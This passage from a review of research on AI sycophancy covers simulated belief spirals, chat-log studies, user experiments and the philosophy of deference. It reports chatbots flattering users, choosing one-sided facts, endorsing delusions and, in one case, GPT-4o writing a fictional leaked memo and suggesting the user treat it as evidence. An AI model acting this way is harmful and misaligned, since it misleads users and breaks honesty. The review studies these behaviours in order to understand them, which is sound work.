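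|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with π, reaching 50% when π is 1 | Fewer spirals, but they still rise with π |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals, with a significant increase only when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 | Fewer than for a naive user, but they rise with π and are significantly above the impartial rate from 0.2 upwards |

When π is 1 and the assistant can invent facts, its replies contain no information about the world. The naive user's early opinions push her towards one hypothesis or the other, so she has a 50% chance of ending up with the wrong one.

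Some naive users also spiralled when talking to an assistant that invented facts at random, but significantly less often than with the sycophantic assistant at every value of π above 0. Random falsehoods tend to cancel out, whereas sycophantic ones keep pushing the user in the direction she already leans.

### Why true facts can still mislead

Suppose a user says she has doubts about the flu shot. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, one of the day's headlines reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic assistant that never lies will mention the allergic reaction.

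In the simulation, 40% of facts support the false hypothesis, but the assistant has two facts to choose from, and the chance that at least one of them supports it is 64%. If the user keeps voicing the false view and π is 1, almost two thirds of the true facts she hears will support it. She would need to see the facts the assistant left out to discover that most facts count against the false view.

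An assistant that can invent facts can mislead a user with less sycophancy than a truthful one. If a user is already close to certain of the false hypothesis and voices it every round, most replies support her error once the sycophancy rate π passes about 0.17 with an inventing assistant, compared with about 0.42 with a truthful one. Below the relevant threshold, the replies tend to move her back towards the truth, although an unlucky run can still leave her more than 99% confident in the false hypothesis.

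A user who understood the selection could correct for it. Suppose she knew that the assistant always mentioned the more agreeable of two true facts. It would have an agreeable fact to mention 84% of the time if her view were true and 64% of the time if it were false, so she should count such a fact as 1.31 to 1 in favour of her view, rather than the 1.5 to 1 a naive user would give it. The assistant would mention an unwelcome fact only if neither fact supported her, which has a 36% chance if she is wrong and a 16% chance if she is right, so she should count that fact as 2.25 to 1 against her view.

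Real questions usually involve more than two facts. If the assistant had ten to choose from, it could nearly always find one that supported the user's view, whether or not the user was right. Hearing that fact should then multiply the odds that the user is right by only about 1.006, yet a naive user who voiced the false view would hear support for it in more than 99% of replies. The model uses two facts for convenience, so its results probably understate how much a well-informed and truthful assistant could mislead a user.

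### Users who know about sycophancy

The informed user estimates both which hypothesis is true and how sycophantic the assistant is, starting with every value of π equally likely. If the assistant invents facts and π is high, its replies follow her own messages so closely that she soon notices, stops learning from it, and stays near even odds. If π is low, most replies are honest and guide her to the truth. In between, the assistant is honest often enough to earn some trust, and she can mistake a run of agreeable replies for evidence. She is therefore most at risk of a confident error when π is roughly between 0.1 and 0.5.

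A sycophantic assistant that says only true things is harder for the user to detect. Everything it says is correct, and its replies follow her messages less closely because it sometimes has no agreeable fact to offer. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why informed users spiralled more often with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up, and why the risk did not fall again at high values of π.

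The paper correctly presents the informed user's errors as proof that even an ideal reasoner who knows about sycophancy is vulnerable, but the vulnerability is small. When someone with an accurate model of the assistant is 99% confident, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. So an informed user who starts at even odds reaches 99% confidence in the false hypothesis in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. Sycophancy can raise this rate at some values of π only if the rate is lower at others. Spirals are common only among naive users, who reason perfectly from a false belief about the assistant.

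The paper argues that even small risks matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason for developers to care, but for someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant, it matters more that understanding how the assistant selects its replies removes most of the danger.

A user who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy may still not know how much to discount its replies. Allan Brooks came to believe, during long conversations with a chatbot, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to press reports of his transcripts, which Chandra and colleagues cite, he eventually suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic but continued to spiral. The simulated informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic reply comes about and revises her estimate of π after every message. Someone in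 Brooks's position has only a general worry and may keep giving each new reply too much weight. We can't tell from a single case whether this happened to Brooks, or how he would have fared with a more critical assistant.

According to the magazine Elle Egypt, Brooks recovered through contact with other people and later built a support group for others with similar experiences. The simulation doesn't include this kind of recovery, because its users talk only to the AI.

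### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated user never reads a book, asks a friend or runs a test. Even a modest amount of independent evidence changes the outcome. Suppose the assistant tells only the truth, π is 0.6, and the user keeps voicing the false view. Out of 100 replies, about 54 will support that view and 46 will not, a net lead of 8 or 9 for the false view. If she also came across 50 facts from sources not influenced by her opinion, about 20 would support the false view and 30 the true one, slightly more than enough to cancel that lead. When π is 1, she would need about 140 such facts to cancel the assistant's effect.

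Every fact in the simulation also carries the same weight, whereas in reality one piece of evidence can settle a question. A flaw in a proof outweighs any number of encouraging remarks, so a claimed mathematical discovery is among the easier beliefs to test if someone competent checks the proof. The simulation more closely resembles broad judgements about politics or history, which rarely have a decisive test.

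The results also depend on the value of π. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50–70% for leading models from SycEval. But SycEval measures how often models give in to a rebuttal, which is different from choosing a reply to suit an opinion, and the figure comes from models from 2025 or earlier. The simulation shows how a spiral can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how many users of today's assistants will have one.

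Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with their own model. If users know roughly how slanted an assistant's advice usually is, they can correct for the slant and still use the information. Sycophancy then distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they are used to, or when they have not learned to expect it. The two models' results conflict less than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann assume that users know the slant, while the informed user in the simulation has to estimate it from the same replies she is trying to interpret.

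They also have evidence that real advice does more than repeat the user's view. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a standard assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who began with opposite leanings made more similar choices in the end. An assistant that favors the user's side but includes some opposing arguments resembles the simulation at a moderate value of π, where most users move towards the truth.

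### Models with a tipping point

Later models change the simulation's assumptions about the user and the world around her. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow the mathematics that physicists use for feedback. Let L be the log-odds of the false view against the true one, so that L is 0 when the user is undecided. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial bias, L changes at the rate:

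aL − r(e^L − e^−L)

The first term pushes the user further in the direction she already leans. The second pulls her back towards indecision, more strongly when r is larger. The feedback strength a is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she responds to flattery. When L is small, the pull is about 2rL, so the push is stronger whenever a is greater than 2r.

When r is 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1. Below it, the user always drifts back to even odds. If a is 2, she settles at about 90% confidence in one view or the other, depending on which way she leaned at first. A small increase in feedback near the tipping point can therefore turn a passing suspicion into a settled belief.

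Steady outside evidence can correct her false belief if it is strong enough. In the equation, removing the belief takes a constant push towards the truth of about 0.33 when a = 1.5, and about 0.90, nearly three times as much, when a = 2. Ghosh and colleagues also find that an assistant adds to the feedback when it picks true facts to suit the user, which agrees with the earlier simulation.

The equations are not fitted to any data, so the numbers illustrate a pattern and do not predict anyone's behaviour. Unlike the ideal reasoner, the model's user likes flattery, and it affects her beliefs. This makes the model more realistic, but its tipping point is not evidence that careful, unflattered users get trapped. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends this kind of model to a network, where other people also influence the user.

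*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) simulates the user from the original simulation talking to a listener who takes her for an ordinary honest source. At a high value of π, being informed reduced the user's own rate of delusion from about 45% to almost zero, but she still changed her listener's beliefs 85–95% as much as a naive user did. Konigsberg argues that the listener does not discount moderate opinions because they sound reasonable.

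Part of this result comes from how Konigsberg measures influence, which is the difference between what the listener ends up believing and what they would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial assistant. An informed user who learns nothing from a useless assistant has no knowledge to pass on, and this counts as influence even though she hasn't misled anyone. The finding is still relevant to group discussions, because if several colleagues have each talked a question through with an assistant, their agreement may contain less independent evidence than it appears to.

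### What chat logs of real spirals show

Researchers have begun to compare these models with the chat logs of people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore, Anthis and colleagues, draws on 391,562 messages from 19 such people, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the messages that the researchers could match to a language model came from conversations with GPT-4o. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel.

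The researchers used a language model to label the messages and found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of those the chatbots sent. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that the design change they had just described was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots also sometimes explained away evidence against the user's beliefs, as we would expect from the selection models.

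The 70% figure is not an estimate of π, because it includes messages that only summarised what the user had said to show understanding. These made up 36.3% of all chatbot messages and would often be harmless. The logs also come only from people who reported harm. Without similar logs from people who had long conversations without harm, we can't tell whether sycophancy was more common in the spirals than elsewhere.

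Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of logs to study who was influencing whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another one later. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user, which supports the idea of a feedback loop.

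Users strongly affected the chatbot's next message, but the effect faded within a turn or so. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself, which the simulation by Chandra and colleagues leaves out. On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages nearly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by only about 27%.

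A simulated sycophant responds only to the user's latest message, so if she voices a doubt, it supports the doubt. The chatbots in these logs tended to continue with what they had already said, so a user who began to have second thoughts during a spiral might have met resistance from an assistant that had agreed with her until then.

The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages. The difference suggests that the chatbots added material of their own, although their messages may have contained more claims.

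None of this proves that the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues measured whether earlier messages helped to predict later ones, but something the logs don't record, such as a user's worsening illness, could have affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's. An experiment could show whether chatbots cause delusions, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Both studies also draw on the same 19 people, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one alone.

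Simulating users lets researchers test chatbots without putting anyone at risk. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a person drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or pseudoscience in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Human graders scored every reply from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Harmful behaviour included reinforcing delusions and raising the emotional stakes, and in the ordinary ChatGPT interface GPT-4o showed about three times as much of it as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

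An assistant can supply invented evidence without quite lying. In one conversation, a simulated user suspected tampering with vaccine vials, and GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo as a thought experiment. After writing it, GPT-4o said the memo read like a real internal leak and suggested adding it to the user's case file.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results depended on where and when they tested. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the developer interface as in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. In August 2025, an earlier test of GPT-5 through the developer interface had recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. In practice, a developer can change π between conversations, whereas the models of a spiral treat it as a fixed property that a patient user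 could learn.

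## What experiments show about users' opinions and judgement

Experiments can show how an agreeable assistant affects ordinary users, which simulated users and the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm can't. Researchers can randomly assign people to a more sycophantic or less sycophantic assistant and compare them afterwards. The published results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people's views were more extreme and more certain after the conversation, but in another, which covered 30 kinds of decision, a measurably sycophantic assistant moved people away from their initial leaning.

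The experiments measured different outcomes, which don't always change together. People can gain confidence without changing their opinion, or enjoy using an assistant that makes their work worse. The choice of comparison matters just as much, because a sycophantic assistant may appear harmful when compared with a critical one but not when compared with having no assistant.

### Political opinions

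*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans each had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model. A second group discussed it with a model instructed to validate their views, and a third with a model instructed to question their views and introduce other perspectives. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

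The validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, according to figures Iyer quotes from the paper. The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also reduced certainty. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

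These changes are small, but they bear on accuracy because the chatbot validated both supporters and opponents, and the researchers recruited a fairly even mix of Democrats and Republicans. If both sides grew more certain, they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, moved to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy causes its effects. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the researchers split both the validating and the challenging chatbots into versions with and without facts. When the chatbots gave facts, the validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging ones. There was no such difference when the chatbots only validated or only disagreed,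 without giving facts.

People's enjoyment of the conversation depended on validation, while the one-sided facts changed their opinions. This fits the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where badly chosen examples misled people without any flattery.

Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These higher self-ratings are a clearer sign of misjudgement than stronger views on gun control, because a few minutes of a chatbot agreeing with someone about healthcare gives them almost no evidence about their own empathy.

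### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal kind of judgement, whether someone was in the right in a quarrel. In the version of their paper published in *Science* in March 2026, they report three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum, where voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Without knowing the verdict, they read an AI reply that either defended the poster's behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a live model for eight turns.

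All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows the average rating after the sycophantic reply minus the average after the critical one.

| | Imagined quarrel, experiment 1 | Imagined quarrel, experiment 2 | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
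| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, the average rating for being in the right was about 4.2 with the critical model and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, about 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read a defence. The analysis of the letters was exploratory, but it measured something participants did, while the ratings only measured what they expected to do.

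In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Participants who thought an AI had written it trusted the adviser less and rated the reply lower in quality, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to their judgement either. The reply had a larger effect on the views of people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

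The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering model with a critical one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the second model as instructed to criticise the user politely. The study had no group without an AI, and it left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it.

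Another limit of the live chat is that nobody had judged the real quarrels, whereas voters had judged the imagined ones. Some participants were probably in the right, and the critical model, rather than the agreeable one, may have misled them. The live chat does show that people can come away from the same sort of quarrel with quite different views of their own conduct, depending on which assistant they asked.

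### Novices solving a problem

A programming task can show whether agreement makes work worse, because researchers can check whether the program improved. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted mistakes. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other.

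Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each student's messages and listed any misconceptions for the chatbot. The corrective chatbot then tended to correct them without further prompting, while the sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's ideas.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in a standard performance score, compared with about 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied greatly between students, and some made the program worse.

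The students asked both chatbots about mistaken ideas at similar rates and relied on them equally often, but the advice they got differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about an irrelevant fix, took its confirmation to mean they were on the right track, and spent several turns debugging code that could not have helped. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

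Correction did not always work. Another student was sure that a program with only six input features could not be overfitting, which means learning its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new. The corrective chatbot told the student this was wrong, but the student ignored it and later marked it down as unreliable.

Before and after each task, students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot moved their ratings significantly towards the right answers, especially on statements they had got wrong, but the sycophantic chatbot did not. Students' misconceptions persisted with the sycophantic chatbot, but they did not become significantly more confident in them, so Bo and colleagues overstate the result when they say it reinforced misconceptions. The number of statements students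 got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

The performance gap probably overstates what a student would lose by using an ordinary assistant, because the corrective chatbot benefited indirectly from an answer key. The gap also depended on students revealing what they thought. In pilot tests, people who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both chatbots, so the researchers had participants write down their own hypotheses first. Anyone who discusses their own ideas with an assistant is in much the same position as those participants.

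### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. To avoid choosing cases that suited a conclusion, they took 30 decisions from an earlier study by other economists. In one, a participant has $3 and can send part of it to a stranger. There is a 10% chance that the money sent is lost; otherwise, the stranger receives double. In others, people calculate a tax bill, invest in a fund, or judge a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

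In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten of these decisions. They first stated which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, they either had no conversation, talked to an ordinary assistant, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. Each opened with a ready-made message that stated the participant's leaning, so the assistant could agree with it from the start.

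The ordinary assistant favoured its users' side in 62% of the considerations it raised, but talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The final choices of the two groups differed by about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) without a chat and 0.81 with one. Both groups shifted by about the same amount, and the estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions. A coffee purchase was the only decision with even weak statistical evidence that the assistant drove people apart.

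The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted, contrary to the result, that a sycophantic assistant would push the groups apart. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for the prediction, which may have encouraged that answer.

Two people whose opinions converge can both be wrong, and most of the 30 decisions have no correct answer to check against. Where there was one, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more confident, both on those questions and on matters of preference. A useful adviser should make people more confident as their errors shrink, but on matters of preference we can't check whether the added confidence was deserved.

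Some of the convergence may be an artefact, because yes-or-no decisions would also appear to converge if a conversation merely made people choose more randomly. Using participants' confidence in each option instead of their choices lowered the overall estimate from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. However, random choice would not explain why errors got smaller.

When the extra instructions raised the assistant's share of supporting considerations to 77%, participants lost nearly all of the beneficial movement that the ordinary assistant had produced. The two groups ended up 1.00 standard deviations apart, statistically the same as with no conversation, so the additional agreement did not make their opinions more extreme than they would have been without the assistant.

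### Chatbots that argue against a false belief

Other researchers have studied chatbots that argue against a person's beliefs, which the ordinary assistant in those decisions was not meant to do. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2024 *Science* paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The corrective chatbot that helped students repair their programs had a similar effect on more ordinary mistakes.

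These results are good evidence that a conversation with a language model can lead someone to give up a false belief. Because the chatbots that corrected these beliefs disagreed with users, the results are weak evidence about sycophantic assistants. They do undermine one argument for making assistants agreeable, which is that people won't listen to an assistant that disagrees with them.

A model's corrections are less persuasive when people suspect it of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed their own misconceptions with a model. Those who received the stronger of two treatments portraying the model as politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their political and economic opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations.

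That is a problem for honest assistants, because disagreement can look like bias. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased and chatbots that validated them as unbiased. A chatbot that tells someone they are wrong may therefore lose some of its influence, while a sycophantic one still seems fair. Neither experiment tested the whole sequence, from disagreement to suspicion to failed correction, in the same people.

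### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how reliable an assistant was and how much people liked it. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The baseline version had no such instructions. A mildly sycophantic version expressed disagreement very gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

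The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. All four were about equally accurate on questions with no hint of the user's opinion, but their results differed on another set of questions, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. People then used the versions in two studies. In one, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from the assistant, and revised them.

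| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in the emails, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

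People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. Although the objective version was instructed to remain respectful, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy–approval gap. It does not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions that participants never saw. Their ratings come from policy discussions, where there was little to be right or wrong about. The versions also differed in warmth, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its lack of agreement.

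The baseline version kept or reached the right answer under pressure about 60% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version about 9%, yet their ratings for trust, satisfaction and respect did not differ significantly. If people can't notice that difference in accuracy during a conversation, finding an assistant trustworthy is very poor evidence that it will keep a correct answer when challenged.

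The students repairing programs were no better at noticing sycophancy. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. Several who noticed that one chatbot had been less useful blamed themselves for asking bad questions. The students did report that the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas, so asking what each chatbot had added might have revealed more than asking how good it was.

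In the study of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to want to return. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found a heavily sycophantic assistant very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Together with the flat ratings above the baseline in Naveed and Fain's study, this suggests that people rate an assistant lower for challenging them, but little or no higher for agreeing more than usual.

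A developer therefore gains little approval by making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable, but may lose approval at once by making it more critical. In September 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies, and every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations on their decisions. They found no upward trend in this imbalance since 2024. Competition may be keeping sycophancy near its present level, which is reassuring only if that level is acceptable.

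In the studies of opinions and writing, each version had only about 50 users per study, so a change as small as the one Rathje and colleagues found would have been hard to detect. Drops in confidence also didn't follow the order of sycophancy. They were more common with the strongly sycophantic version than with the baseline, but the overall difference between the versions just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests.

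For the emails, the objective version raised final scores by an estimated 0.03 points more than the baseline did, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.18. Feedback improved the emails by only 0.30 points on average, so the study can't rule out a difference half that large. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the emails. People who used the objective version revised more, adding about 15 words compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but their emails did not score detectably higher.

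An email complaining about receiving the wrong headphones is also an easy case. An assistant can flatter the writer and still point out a missing order number, because the writer's opinions aren't in dispute. The students' programs were a harder test, because an assistant that agreed with a student's wrong diagnosis led the student to fix the wrong thing.

### Why the results differ

Two of the projects compared users of an ordinary assistant with people who had no relevant conversation with an assistant, and found similar results. Rathje and colleagues found that an ordinary assistant did not significantly increase the extremity of views on gun control, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that one made people's choices more similar. The alarming figures come from assistants instructed to be sycophantic, or from comparisons with assistants that criticised.

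The results for the two instructed assistants still conflict. One made users' political attitudes more extreme, while the other left users' choices about the same as if they had had no conversation. The most likely explanation is that one assistant's content was more one-sided than the other's. Even the heavily sycophantic assistant in the experiment with 30 decisions devoted 23% of its considerations to the other side.

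Raising the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% weakened convergence by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the relationship were linear, convergence would reach zero at around 80%, or four supporting considerations for every opposing one. Above that share, the assistant would push people's opinions further apart, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations if it gave no opposing considerations at all. These figures are only a rough guide because they extend the line past the averages that the researchers tested. Still, we should expect harm from a chatbot that supplies only facts on the user's side.

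The evidence on flattery fits this account. Across the 30 decisions, flattery predicted the change in people's choices less well than the balance of considerations did. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts and, on questions with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions the assistant asked made a difference, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the result. These are correlations within the experiment, but the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues varied facts and validation separately, and its results were consistent with them.

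Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that a little flattery makes criticism easier to accept, as people sometimes argue, and found none. Opposing considerations and facts had no more influence in conversations where the assistant had also offered more support.

Convergence was about as strong for moral decisions as for others, and for matters of preference as for questions with a right answer. But few people have much of their self-image invested in a moral decision like splitting money with an anonymous stranger. They have more invested in a quarrel with a friend, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is at stake.

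The assistant's knowledge may explain more. An assistant can work out a tax bill better than most people, so even a slanted reply gives the user new information. In a quarrel, it has heard only the user's account, so unless it raises the other person's point of view, its reply adds little beyond a verdict. This suggests that in an intellectual discussion, asking whether one's own theory is convincing is riskier than asking what researchers have found about it.

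The strength of the manipulation explains less than we might expect. Cheng and colleagues matched their sycophantic model to the rate at which leading systems of the time endorsed users' actions, and their critical model was the unusual one. When they tested 11 systems on quarrels in which Reddit voters had blamed the poster, the systems sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's heavily sycophantic assistant, by contrast, was more sycophantic than any of the 102 models they compared it with. Ordinary assistants could therefore be only mildly sycophantic about investments but much too willing to take the user's side in quarrels.

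All the conversations were short. Participants discussing policy averaged between three and four exchanges, and the longest chatbot sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The simulated users who spiralled did so in far longer conversations, of a hundred rounds, so the modest effects in these experiments are not evidence against such spirals.

### Months of use

None of these experiments followed people for months. We can't calculate the long-run effect by multiplying the short-run one, because the long-run effect depends on how much of each change lasts until the next conversation. Suppose a sycophantic chat about politics always adds 4 points of certainty. The total increase levels off at 8 points if half of any gain fades before the next chat, but at 40 if only a tenth fades. None of these studies measured how quickly the effects of sycophantic conversations fade, though the lasting effect on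 conspiracy beliefs suggests that some changes persist.

Experience might also make people better at discounting an AI's agreement. People who used AI at least weekly converged more in the 30 decisions than those who used it less often. Among the students, sycophancy damaged frequent users' beliefs less. Conlon and Schwardmann think these users have learned how slanted the advice usually is.

But people who choose to use AI often may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison does not show how regular use would affect any one person. The frequent users among the students were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, which weakens the idea that they had learned to correct for it. People might discount agreement without being able to describe it, but nobody has shown that they do.

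The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy in economically important decisions, and whether developers could adjust the level for different users. Calacci, who worked on a study of how conversation history affects sycophancy, told Penn State that researchers don't yet know the benefits or risks of extended interaction with models whose responses match a user's outlook.

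A long experiment would have to test how well participants reason without the assistant some weeks later, and track whether they stop consulting other people, who might correct them. These studies did neither, so they don't show whether regular users lose skill. One of the students repairing programs told the researchers, "I don't talk to TAs and profs anymore". The student expected a chatbot to correct any mistakes, and had over-relied on the sycophantic one during the experiment.

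## Deciding which thinking to do oneself

Someone who leaves all their thinking to an assistant may be unable to explain or defend their own opinions, even if the assistant is accurate and never sycophantic. Philosophers disagree about how far people should accept losing this ability in return for better answers. With a sycophantic assistant, a user can lose it without getting better answers.

Suppose a user is working with an assistant on an essay about promises to people who have since died, and has to decide how much of the thinking to leave to the assistant. She argues that breaking a promise is wrong only if it harms the person it was made to, that nothing can harm the dead, and that breaking a promise to a dead person is therefore never wrong. Both premises can be disputed. If someone promises to water a friend's garden but goes to the beach instead, and a week of rain saves the plants,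 the friend has lost nothing but still seems to have reason to complain. And some philosophers think that ruining a dead person's reputation harms that person.

### Why deferring is often rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) calls complete intellectual independence a "romantic ideal" and argues that people who tried to think everything through for themselves would end up with worse beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though he didn't have the evidence himself and could not have gathered the evidence for everything he believed. But he had good reason to think that other people had done the necessary research. Researchers depend on each other in the same way. One physics paper he discusses had 99 authors, and about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number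 in it.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson can raise an objection to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. The layperson may therefore have to accept that the objection fails even though it still seems good. Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to social pressure. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend judgement if possible.

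On this view, the essay writer can rely on a competent assistant to tell her what philosophers have written about harm to the dead. She has less reason to defer to it on whether her argument succeeds, because philosophers disagree and she can judge parts of the argument herself. Hardwig thinks that bias matters much less between equals, who can test each other's arguments instead of taking them on trust. The garden example is as good an objection even if it comes from a biased source.

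Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that if I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth about a question, that person's belief should replace my own reasons for and against the answer, not just be added to them. She calls this pre-emption, and defends it partly by comparing track records. Suppose an adviser answers 85% of yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly, and a user answers 60% correctly. If the user follows her own judgement in one case in five, and can't tell which cases the adviser gets wrong, she is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%), compared with 85% if she always follows the adviser.

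An authority in this sense doesn't have to be a person; Zagzebski's example is a satellite navigation system. She also thinks pre-emption is compatible with autonomy, because people who defer have decided, by their own careful reflection, that the authority is worth following.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that people can also suspend judgement, so someone who disagrees with an authority might do better to believe neither side. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending judgement too, and that following this advice would still give the best record. Her reply works only if the authority is willing to call a question open. An honest adviser would tell the essay writer that philosophers are divided about the dead, but a sycophantic one might tell her she has settled the matter. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues that people should neither always replace their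 own reasons with an authority's belief nor always add it to them.

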